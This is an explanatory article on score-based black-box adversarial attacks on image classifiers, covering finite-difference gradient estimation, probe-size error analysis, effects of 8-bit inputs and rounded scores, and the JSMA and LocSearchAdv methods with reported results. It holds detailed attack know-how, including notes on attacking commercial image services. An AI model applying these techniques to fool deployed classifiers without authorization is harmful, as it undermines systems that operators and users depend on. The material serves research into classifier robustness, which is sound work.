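# Score-based black-box adversarial attacks that estimate gradients numerically

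## What a score-based attack sees and what it needs

A score-based black-box adversarial attack makes a machine-learning classifier err by changing its input slightly, using only the scores the classifier returns. The attacker does not know the model's weights, the internal values set during training. The attacker sends in an input, reads the score for each class, then sends in a slightly different input and reads the scores again. The attacker uses the differences to estimate the gradient, the list of slopes that show how fast the output changes with each input value. Someone with the weights could compute the gradient exactly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

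Researchers had fooled linear spam filters with altered messages by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Work on deep networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for people to notice could switch a network's prediction. They coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. Most of the attacks that followed were white-box, meaning they assume the attacker has the model's weights. A company that offers image recognition over the internet usually keeps its weights private and only answers queries. A query is one input sent to the model and the scores that come back. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorted attacks by what the attacker can observe and put those that rely on scores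 in a separate class.

### The classifier as a function

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents an image as a list x of pixel values, each between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Inception-v3, a widely used network, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so it is a function of 268,203 numbers.

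For each class i the network computes a raw value Z(x)ᵢ, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. Suppose a network sorts images into three classes and gives a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for bus. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the predicted label is "cat".

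Logits and probabilities both count as scores, but logits carry more information. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so an attacker who sees only probabilities can recover only the gaps between logits. The probabilities may also barely change when a logit does. If the dog logit in the example rises by 0.1, the cat probability falls from 0.705 to 0.687. If the logits were ten times as large (30, 20 and 0), the same rise would leave the cat probability at 1.000 to three decimal places. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had a similar effect because it inflated the logits until the probabilities stuck at 0 and 1. It cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but as Brendel and colleagues recount, the rate recovered almost completely once attackers worked on the logits instead.

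### Goals and distances

An adversarial example is an input x′ that the classifier mislabels, even though it is close to an original input x that the classifier labels correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because the chosen label may start far behind the top one. For the cat photograph, an untargeted attack only has to close a gap of 1 between the logits for "cat" and "dog", but an attack targeting "bus" has to close a gap of 3 and also raise "bus" above "dog".

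Either way, the attacker needs a single number to raise or lower. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), that number is the gap between the two largest probabilities, here 0.446, which the attacker tries to shrink until the two classes swap places. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), the attacker instead tries to raise the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. Doubling a probability always adds the same amount to its logarithm, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.6.

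"Close" needs a measure as well, and the literature mostly uses three. Write δ for the change x′ − x.

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values have moved.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

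The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes in opposite ways. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 in an Inception-sized image gives a norm of 1 on all three measures. Changing every value in the image by 0.01 instead gives an L0 norm of 89,401 pixels, an L2 norm of about 5.2 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. An L-infinity limit of 0.02 therefore allows only the second change, while an L2 limit of 2 allows only the first. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is closest to human judgement, and they regard none of them as a perfect measure.

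Some attacks look for any error within a fixed distortion limit, while others look for the smallest distortion that produces an error. An attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, therefore means little without the norm and the distortion limit. For black-box attacks, the rate is also hard to interpret without the query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per input.

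### Why a gradient helps

Consider a model with only two pixels and a linear score,

s(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5,

which answers "A" when s is positive and "B" when it is negative. At x = (0.60, 0.50) the score is 0.20, so the answer is "A". The gradient of s is (2, −3): the score rises by 2 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 3 for each unit added to the second. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first pixel and increases the second. The signed-gradient step does this by the same amount ε at every pixel and ignores how steep each slope is:

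x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x))

With ε = 0.05, the new input is (0.55, 0.55) and the score is 1.10 − 1.65 + 0.50 = −0.05, so the answer is now "B".

There are four ways to move both pixels by 0.05, up or down, and only this one changes the answer. The other three leave the score at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45. Moving just one pixel by 0.05 isn't enough either. With two pixels an attacker could try every combination, but with n values there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the gradient shows the right one at once.

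A signed step's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if the weights of a linear model with n inputs have average magnitude m, a signed step of size ε shifts the score by εmn, because the small contributions from every pixel all push the score in the same direction. The L-infinity norm stays at ε however large n becomes. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are of similar magnitude, a random pattern of pluses and minuses typically shifts the score by only about εm√n. For 268,203 values, that is roughly 500 times less than the shift from the signed step. This is why a classifier can be unaffected by visible static and still fail on a change that nobody would notice.

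A neural network is not linear, so for a network the step is an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues took the gradient of the training loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true label a low probability, and moved every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. They call this the fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted to a probability, the step is exactly the worst change possible within the limit. On handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the digits easily. With the same ε, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, which suggests that the linear approximation works fairly well for networks.

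In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that, for two-class convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient-descent step flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of that step is of the order of the input's own length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. This is essentially the shortest distance at which any attack could work. The proof needs three facts: the network's output is not large, its gradient is not small, and the gradient barely changes in a small ball around the input. The third matters most to an attacker who must estimate gradients from queries, because one good estimate remains valid for the whole step. But the theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, and training can change how the output varies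 around an input.

### Four kinds of access

Brendel and colleagues distinguish four attackers. The table sets out what each of them observes, with the cat photograph as the example.

| Access | What the attacker observes | For the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's internals, and so the exact slope of the loss at every input value | One slope per input value, and the scores too |
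| Score | Probabilities or logits for any input the attacker sends | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 |
| Transfer | The training data, but nothing from the model itself | Slopes of a substitute model that the attacker trains |
| Label only | The predicted class for any input the attacker sends | "cat" |

The transfer attacker computes an adversarial example on the substitute and hopes that it also fools the real model, which it often does.

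Brendel and colleagues describe score-based attackers as using the scores to estimate the gradient numerically. In the two-pixel model, a query at (0.60, 0.50) returns 0.20, one at (0.61, 0.50) returns 0.22 and one at (0.60, 0.51) returns 0.17. Dividing each change by 0.01 gives slopes of 2 and −3, so the attacker gets the full gradient from three queries without knowing the weights. A label-only attacker would have received the label "A" for all three queries.

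The taxonomy names two main examples of score-based attacks, both black-box versions of well-known white-box methods. The first, from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), adapts the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). JSMA, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), uses derivatives to rank the pixels and then changes only the most influential. The second, *ZOO* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), uses estimated gradients to adapt Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches by gradient descent for the smallest change that works. The term "numerical gradient estimate" describes ZOO exactly but the black-box JSMA more loosely, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call their method gradient-free and say only that it approximates the gradient implicitly.

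Terminology varies between papers. Papernot and colleagues earlier called anyone who can query the model an "oracle" attacker. Brendel and colleagues avoid the word because it does not specify what the oracle reveals. Chen and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who can send queries and use "no-box" for those who cannot. NIST applies "black-box" to both score-based and label-only attacks, and calls the latter "decision-based".

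In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) separate services that return a score for every class from those that return scores for only the top few. This difference can determine whether an attack is possible. If a service reported only its two best classes for the cat photograph, an attacker aiming for "bus" would see no score for "bus" and so have no slope to measure. Chen and colleagues assume a score for every class, while Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan need only the probability of the true class and a ranked list of the top labels.

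Partial scores are common in practice, but most score-based research assumes the attacker sees scores for every class. Brendel and colleagues turned to label-only attacks partly because, they argue, real applications rarely expose scores. That claim seems too strong, since Clarifai, the commercial image-recognition service on which they tested their attack, did return confidence scores for the classes it identified, and they chose to withhold them from the attack. Suya and colleagues judge that most deployed prediction services report scores for a few likely classes, yet they found only one attack in the literature designed for that case.

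Brendel and colleagues also hold that score-based attacks are easy to stop. Does dropout, which randomly switches off units of the network, impede the numerical estimate as severely as they say? They also say that many robust training methods create sharp-edged plateaus, regions around an input where the loss is nearly flat. Do these plateaus hide the slope from an attacker who estimates it from scores as well as from one who computes it?

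## Estimating a gradient from differences in scores

In the two-pixel model, three queries gave the exact gradient because the score was linear. A neural network's score curves as the input moves, so dividing the change in score by the distance moved gives an average slope over that distance, which differs from the slope at the image itself. The error depends on the probe size h, the distance the attacker moves the input. Estimators based on score differences date from the first score-based attacks, and in 2026 Javeri and colleagues still describe them as widely used.

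### One-sided and symmetric differences

Write f for the number the attacker wants to raise or lower, and let a single input value x vary while all the others stay fixed. Taylor's theorem expresses f at a nearby point through its derivatives at x:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) + (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

Subtracting f(x) and dividing by h gives the one-sided difference:

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h = f′(x) + (h/2) f″(x) + …

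The attacker wants f′(x), so the terms after it in the series are error. The largest, (h/2) f″(x), is proportional to h. Numerical analysts call this truncation error because it comes from cutting the series short.

A second probe in the opposite direction removes most of it. Replacing h by −h flips the sign of the odd terms and leaves the even ones alone:

f(x − h) = f(x) − h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) − (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

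When the attacker subtracts this series from the first, the f″ terms cancel. Dividing by 2h gives the symmetric difference, also called the central difference:

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / (2h) = f′(x) + (h²/6) f‴(x) + …

The error is now of order h². In the cat photograph example, suppose that raising one pixel value by t raises the "dog" logit by t and changes nothing else. The true slope of the cat probability is −0.18304. With h = 0.1, the one-sided difference gives −0.18740, an error of about 2.4%, while the symmetric difference gives −0.18300, an error of about 0.03%. Shrinking h to 0.01 cuts the one-sided error by a factor of ten and the symmetric error by a factor of a hundred.

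Adding the two series instead of subtracting them isolates the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes:

[f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)] / h² ≈ f″(x)

In the example this gives −0.0880, which matches the true value to three significant figures. The formula reuses both probes from the symmetric difference and otherwise needs only f(x). Chen and colleagues point out that f(x) is the same for every pixel, so with one extra query the attacker can estimate second derivatives for the whole image.

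Both error formulas assume that f is smooth. Many image networks, including Inception-v3, use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and these units put kinks in f. If a probe straddles a kink, the symmetric difference gives a mixture of the slopes on the two sides, and the error doesn't shrink in proportion to h² until the probe is short enough to stay on one side.

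### The cost of a full gradient

Each input value needs its own probe. For p input values, one-sided differences take p + 1 queries, because all the probes share the same f(x), and symmetric differences take 2p. Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, and *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the one-sided count for one full gradient as 268,204 queries. Symmetric differences would take 536,406. An attacker with the weights gets the same slopes from a single backward pass.

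According to Chen and colleagues, one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at 10 milliseconds, a symmetric estimate of one gradient takes about an hour and a half if the queries run one after another. A gradient-descent attack may need hundreds of steps, and 100 steps would require 53.6 million queries. Even for a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a single gradient still takes 24,576 queries.

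No practical attack on large images measures the full gradient at every step. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) estimates that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including those that estimate slopes one coordinate at a time, need on the order of millions of queries. ImageNet is the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A few million queries are enough for fewer than ten full symmetric gradient estimates at Inception's input size, so these attacks must change the image long before they have measured every slope.

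### How small the probe should be

The Taylor formulas suggest making h as small as possible. Computer arithmetic sets a limit in the other direction. A model returns f(x) with some small error, if only because the computer stores numbers to a fixed precision. Let ε be the largest such error. The difference between two returned values can then be wrong by 2ε, and dividing by 2h turns this into an error of up to ε/h in the slope. The total error of the symmetric difference is therefore at most about

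ε/h + |f‴| h²/6.

The first term grows as h shrinks and the second grows as h increases. Setting the derivative of the sum with respect to h to zero gives −ε/h² + |f‴|h/3 = 0, so the best probe size is

h = (3ε / |f‴|)^(1/3).

*Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) derives a general rule for any finite-difference scheme. For the one-sided difference, the rule gives the same formula, h = 2√(ε/|f″|).

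Scores can contain errors even when the classifier is deterministic. Such a classifier returns the same slightly wrong score each time it receives the same image, so an attacker can't reduce the error by repeating the query and averaging the scores.

A 32-bit floating-point number between 1 and 2 has a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If ε has that value and f‴ = 1, the best symmetric probe size is (1.8 × 10⁻⁷)^(1/3), or about 0.006 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the error bounds at several probe sizes, with f″ = 1 for the one-sided column.

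| Probe size h | One-sided error, at most | Symmetric error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0056 | 0.0028 | 0.000016 |
| 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.000018 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00012 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |
| 0.000001 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

ZOO uses h = 0.0001, where the error bound is almost 40 times its minimum. The true rounding error is probably larger than 6 × 10⁻⁸, because each of a network's millions of operations rounds, and a larger ε would make the best probe larger still. Rounding affects the second-derivative estimate far more. Its rounding error can reach 4ε/h², which is 24 at h = 0.0001, while the true value is perhaps 1. Under comparable assumptions, Shi and colleagues' rule gives a best probe of about 0.04 for a second derivative.

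The exact choice of h matters little near the optimum. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, recommend h = (6ε/|f‴|)^(1/3), which makes the two error terms equal. This h is 26% larger than the best one, but its error bound is only 6% higher.

An attacker doesn't know f″ or f‴, but can find a reasonable h by experiment. Shi and colleagues' procedure for one-sided differences computes

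r = |f(x + 4h) − 4f(x + h) + 3f(x)| / (8ε),

a combination in which the slope cancels and the curvature remains. If r is below 1.5, rounding error dominates and h is too small, so the procedure multiplies it by four. If r is above 6, curvature dominates and the procedure divides h by four. Once it has a value on each side, it tries the midpoint. Running this at every pixel would cost more than the gradient itself, so an attacker would have to tune h on a few pixels and use the result for the rest.

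Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, measured how the probe size h affects an attack's success. The attack targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for each of 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a limit of a million queries. To save queries, each probe changed all the pixels at once in a random pattern. With symmetric differences, the attack succeeded on every image at h = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. With one-sided differences, it succeeded on 9.88% of images at h = 0.01, 91.59% at 0.001 and 99.89% at 0.0001.

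This is roughly what the error formulas predict. A probe of 0.01 in every pixel of such an image has an L2 length of about 5.2, which is long enough for curvature to make a one-sided estimate inaccurate. At h = 0.0001, however, the one-sided attack needed fewer queries, with a median of 10,244 compared with 19,916 for the symmetric version using the same kind of random pattern.

### What the interface does to the probe

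The error analysis so far assumes that the attacker can send any real number as a pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart. ZOO's probe of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of that gap. If a service accepts only 8-bit images, rounding removes the probe, so the two queries return the same score and the estimated slope is zero at every pixel.

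Starting from an image whose values lie between levels would not help much. For about 5% of the pixels, the two probes would fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. The model's input would then change by a whole level, and the attacker, dividing by 0.0002, would overestimate the slope about twentyfold. The estimates for the other 95% would still be zero.

The attacker can solve this by probing in whole levels. With h = 1/255, the symmetric bound in the table is 0.000018, barely above the minimum, so under those assumptions an 8-bit interface hardly reduces the attacker's accuracy. Pixels already at 0 or 255 can be probed in only one direction, so they require the one-sided estimate.

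Most published attacks did not face this restriction. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, reviewed 35 methods for generating adversarial examples and found that 34, including ZOO, work with continuous pixel values. They also object that ZOO calls the model's own pixel-scaling step directly, which gives it more access than a black-box attacker should have. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) makes the same complaint about several query-based attacks, whose small changes would not survive rounding or image compression at each query.

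Bu and colleagues then tested the attacks after converting the finished adversarial images to ordinary 8-bit images. On 100 ImageNet photographs, ZOO's success rate against Inception-v3 fell from 58% to 6%, and the attack from *Prior Convictions* fell from 94% to 11%. These drops are weak evidence about gradient estimates, because Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses exact gradients, also fell from 100% to 10%. That attack and ZOO both search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the point where the label flips, and rounding can push the image back.

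*Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) compares attacks that send 32-bit images with the same attacks restricted to 8-bit images. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, an attack called SimBA cut a network's accuracy from 87.9% to 10.2% with 32-bit queries, but only to 29.0% with 8-bit ones. The 8-bit restriction also raised its average number of queries per successful attack from 179 to 487. A second attack, LeBA, left 1.1% accuracy with 32-bit queries and 11.9% with 8-bit queries. At twice the distortion limit, LeBA left 0.1% and 0.6%, so the restriction made less difference when larger distortions were allowed.

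*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) reports a milder effect. Rounding every pixel to the nearest level after each update only slightly increased the average L2 distortion and the number of queries. The two results are hard to reconcile exactly because the attacks and distortion measures differ. Neither study tried a probe of 0.0001 through an 8-bit interface, but rounding would certainly erase a change that small.

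### How many decimals the scores carry

Rounding the scores also increases the possible error in the gradient estimate. If a service rounds its scores to four decimals, ε rises to 0.00005. With f‴ = 1, the best probe size then grows to about 0.05 and the error bound to 0.0014. With two decimals, ε is 0.005, the best probe size is about 0.25, and the bound is 0.03.

In the cat photograph, moving the pixel by one level in each direction gives cat probabilities of 0.7047 and 0.7061. A service that reports two decimals returns 0.70 and 0.71, so the attacker computes a slope of −1.28, which is seven times too steep. The two scores differ only because the starting probability, 0.7054, is close to a rounding threshold. From most other starting points, both scores would round to the same value and the estimate would be zero. Moving the pixel by 0.25 in each direction gives 0.66 and 0.75, and a slope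 of −0.18, which is nearly right.

Taking logarithms magnifies the rounding error for unlikely classes. An error of 0.00005 in a probability of 0.01 becomes an error of about 0.005 in its logarithm, a hundred times larger. A probability below 0.00005 is rounded to 0.0000, which has no usable logarithm, so a targeted attack on a very unlikely class may have no score differences to measure at the start.

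Commercial services have not always returned scores this coarse. *Simple Blackbox Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced SimBA, describes the scores from Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision as continuous-valued. That description does not specify how many decimals an attacker receives, but Bhagoji (2018), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, reports successful gradient-estimation attacks on classifiers hosted by Clarifai, so Clarifai's scores were precise enough for gradient estimation.

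### Why a rough estimate can suffice

Many attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, use only the sign of each slope, so an estimate that is off by half still produces the right step if its sign is correct. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for not worrying much about numerical accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues tested how many signs an attack needs. They computed the true gradient signs for 1,000 random ImageNet images, then kept a random share of them and randomized the rest. When they kept only 20%, a single step of 0.05 per pixel still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. Half of the random signs are correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were right. In a linear model, keeping 20% of the signs preserves about 20% of the full shift in score, which with 268,203 values is around a hundred times what a random pattern achieves. *There are No Bit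 Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) therefore argues for estimating only the signs.

Finite-difference errors should do less harm than the errors in that experiment, which affected steep and shallow slopes alike. An error of at most 0.0006 can reverse a sign only where the slope is smaller than 0.0006, and those pixels contribute least to the attack. If a signed step of 0.01 raised the loss of an Inception-sized network by 5, and the loss were linear, the average slope would be about 0.0019, three times the worst error at ZOO's probe size.

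Attacks that limit L2 distortion also use the relative sizes of the slopes, so they depend on the direction of the whole estimated gradient. Berahas and colleagues bound its total error by √p times the error in a single slope, which comes to 0.31 at h = 0.0001. An average slope of 0.0019 implies a gradient with a length of at least 0.97, so the estimate points within about 19 degrees of the true gradient. With floating-point access, that is accurate enough to follow, even though ZOO's probe is far from optimal.

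Coarse scores are harder to tolerate, because rounding can reduce a difference to zero, which has no sign. Rounding never reverses the order of two losses, so any nonzero difference still has the correct sign. If the attacker in this example sees the loss to four decimals and probes by one 8-bit level, the current loss will typically lie about 0.000025 from the nearest rounding threshold. Only pixels with slopes above 0.0064, more than three times the average, would change the returned value. With two decimals, the required slope rises to 0.64, over 300 times the average, and the attacker would have to move many pixels together to see any change.

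## Black-box JSMA by greedy local search

An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, needs to find the pixels that most influence the score and does not need an accurate derivative for every input value. JSMA finds these pixels with exact derivatives, while LocSearchAdv, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's black-box version, changes one pixel at a time and observes the score.

### JSMA with access to the weights

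JSMA takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per input value. The entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the slope of class j's output as input value i rises. Papernot and colleagues combine each column into a saliency value for a chosen target class t:

S(x, t)ᵢ = 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S(x, t)ᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise

An input value is salient if increasing it raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. The attack increases the most salient value, recomputes the Jacobian at the altered image, and repeats, without undoing earlier changes, until the classifier outputs the target label or the attack reaches the limit on changed pixels.

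Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search over pairs and add the two pixels' derivatives. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, while another has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails on its own, but their totals are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair qualifies, with a saliency of 26.55. A 28 by 28 image has about 307,000 pairs to compare, which is manageable, but a 224 by 224 photograph has about 1.26 billion.

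On LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the attack set each chosen pixel to its maximum and could change up to 14.5% of the pixels. It reached the target label 97.10% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. The attack succeeded only 64.7% of the time when it darkened pixels instead.

Papernot and colleagues use the derivatives of the logits because the softmax function makes the derivatives of the probabilities extreme. Carlini and Wagner call this version JSMA-Z and the version that uses probabilities JSMA-F. In JSMA-F, the class probabilities add up to 1, so the derivatives of the other classes sum to minus the target's derivative. The saliency of a single input value is therefore the square of the target's derivative wherever that derivative is positive, and an attacker needs only the target class's gradient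 to rank the pixels.

Finite differences could estimate the whole Jacobian. Each query returns a score for every class, so 785 queries give all ten rows for a digit image. Recomputing the Jacobian for each of 16 pixel pairs would take about 12,600 queries. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single Jacobian would take 150,529 queries.

### LocSearchAdv, round by round

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan began with a cruder experiment on normalised images, whose values the network's preprocessing has shifted and scaled to lie on both sides of zero. They replaced each colour value of a randomly picked pixel with p times the value's sign. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, almost 80% of randomly picked pixels changed the label at p = 100, but no real image contains values that large. LocSearchAdv chooses its pixels more carefully so that the finished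 image stays within the valid range.

1. The attack picks a set of candidate pixels. In the first round this is a random 10% of the image.
2. For each candidate, it queries a copy of the current image in which only that pixel has changed, again to p times the sign of each value, and records the probability of the true class.
3. It ranks the candidates by how far that probability fell and keeps the top t.
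4. It changes those t pixels together, by a different rule. Each colour value is multiplied by r = 3/2, and a result outside the valid range wraps round to the other end.
5. It queries the new image and stops if the true class is no longer on top.
6. Otherwise, the next candidates are the pixels in small squares around the t pixels it has just changed, reaching d pixels to each side.

The published pseudocode sorts the candidates by "descending" probability of the true class, which, taken literally, would keep the least useful pixels. The accompanying text makes clear that the candidates that lower this probability the most should come first.

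In the experiments, t and d were both 5 and the attack ran for at most 150 rounds, so it could change no more than 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it did not change that pixel again for 30 rounds. It raised p when the probes left the true class's probability near 1 and lowered p when the average probability was low, for example below 0.3.

### In what sense this estimates a gradient

The fall in step 3 is the numerator of a one-sided difference, with its sign reversed. LocSearchAdv never divides it by the distance the pixel moved, so a pixel with a moderate slope that moves far can outrank a steeper one that moves less. The starting score isn't needed either, because it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. The pixel also moves much too far for the difference to be a good estimate of the slope at the image itself. What Brendel and colleagues regard as a numerical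 estimate therefore amounts to a ranking of pixels to change.

The probes do not determine the direction of the change. Suppose the valid range is −1 to 1 and p is 10. A value of 0.5 rises to 10 in the probe and to 0.75 in the real change, so both increase it. A value of 0.8 also rises to 10 in the probe, but the real change multiplies it by 3/2 to give 1.2, which wraps round to −0.8. In that second case, if the score were linear, a pixel that made the true class less likely in the probe would make it more likely in the real change. LocSearchAdv keeps the new image regardless, because it never checks whether the probability fell.

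Large probes have the advantage that rounding pixels to 8 bits or scores to a few decimals is much less likely to erase their effect. But Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan put no limit on p, so the probe images can lie outside the valid range even though the final image does not. An attacker querying an ordinary image service would have to cap p.

To test whether the ranking resembles one based on true gradients, they computed the saliency of each pixel in ImageNet photographs, defined as the largest absolute slope of the true class's probability with respect to any of the pixel's three colour values. More than 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv chose were in the top 10% by saliency, against 10% expected by chance. Their significance test treats about 200 chosen pixels as independent draws. But the search picks pixels in clusters, and neighbouring pixels often have similar saliency, so the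 evidence is weaker than the test result suggests. The resemblance is also only partial, since up to 77% of the chosen pixels were outside the top 10%.

A low overlap need not count against the attack, because even an exact gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full pixel change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests this prediction using the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. For two robust ImageNet models, the gradient predicted that changing any of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the largest gradients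 were also the ones where the score curved most.

For a sparse attack, probing with a large change can therefore be more informative than an accurate derivative, provided the attack then makes that change. LocSearchAdv only partly meets this condition.

### Results and query counts

The table gives results for six of the networks that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked. Their error rates cover the whole test set, including images the network misclassified before the attack. The attack success rates are calculated from the two error columns and count only images the network first classified correctly. Network-in-Network and VGG are convolutional designs, and batch normalisation rescales values inside a network.

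| Images and network | Error before attack | Error after attack | Attack success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, Network-in-Network, batch-normalised | 0.33% | 91.42% | 91.4% | 2.24% |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network, batch-normalised | 11.65% | 97.63% | 97.3% | 3.75% |
| STL10, Network-in-Network, batch-normalised | 29.81% | 58.17% | 40.4% | 1.20% |
| STL10, Network-in-Network, not batch-normalised | 35.47% | 52.65% | 26.6% | 1.17% |
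| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 84.6% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, 19-layer VGG | 46.40% | 72.07% | 47.9% | 0.55% |

STL10 consists of 96 by 96 colour photographs. In their single-pixel experiment, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that one pixel may matter less in such images than in smaller ones. Resolution can't fully explain the low success rates, since the attack did much better on VGG CNN-S, which uses even larger images. That network misclassified more than half of its test images before any attack, and its correct predictions may have had lower confidence.

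The comparison with the white-box fast gradient sign method is mixed. On the batch-normalised CIFAR-10 network in the table, that method reached an error rate of only 70.69%, and on four batch-normalised VGG networks it produced no adversarial images. This failure looks more like masked gradients or a fault in the set-up than robustness, because LocSearchAdv raised the error rate of one of those networks to 97.51%. The gradient method, which changes every pixel, did better on the 19-layer VGG, with 85.05% error to LocSearchAdv's 72.07%, and on the STL10 network without batch normalisation, with 87.16% to 52.65%.

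Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan do not report query counts, but these can be estimated from the settings. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the first round takes about 5,000 queries. Each later round takes at most 500 probes by the paper's bound of 2d × 2d × t, or 605 if both edges of each square count, plus one query to check the new image. Using the paper's bound, all 150 rounds would need up to about 80,000 queries.

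A successful attack on VGG CNN-S changed about 216 pixels. At five pixels per round, that takes at least 43 rounds, or roughly 26,000 queries if the squares never overlapped. Estimating one full gradient by one-sided differences would take almost six times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, the local search saves few or no queries. It changed 38 pixels on average, which implies about eight rounds and up to 3,600 queries, while a full gradient takes 3,073.

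### Estimating JSMA's gradient directly

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) includes a more literal black-box JSMA as a baseline for its own attack. The baseline estimates the gradient of the loss with symmetric differences, moving all the pixels at once in random directions, and adds each new measurement to a running estimate at the original image. After every ten queries, it takes the k pixels with the largest estimated gradients, sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient, and checks the label.

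They estimate one gradient instead of the whole Jacobian, and give query efficiency as a reason. That reason is weak if the attacker sees every class's score, because the same queries could be used to estimate all thousand rows of the Jacobian, although storing and updating the rows would take more computation.

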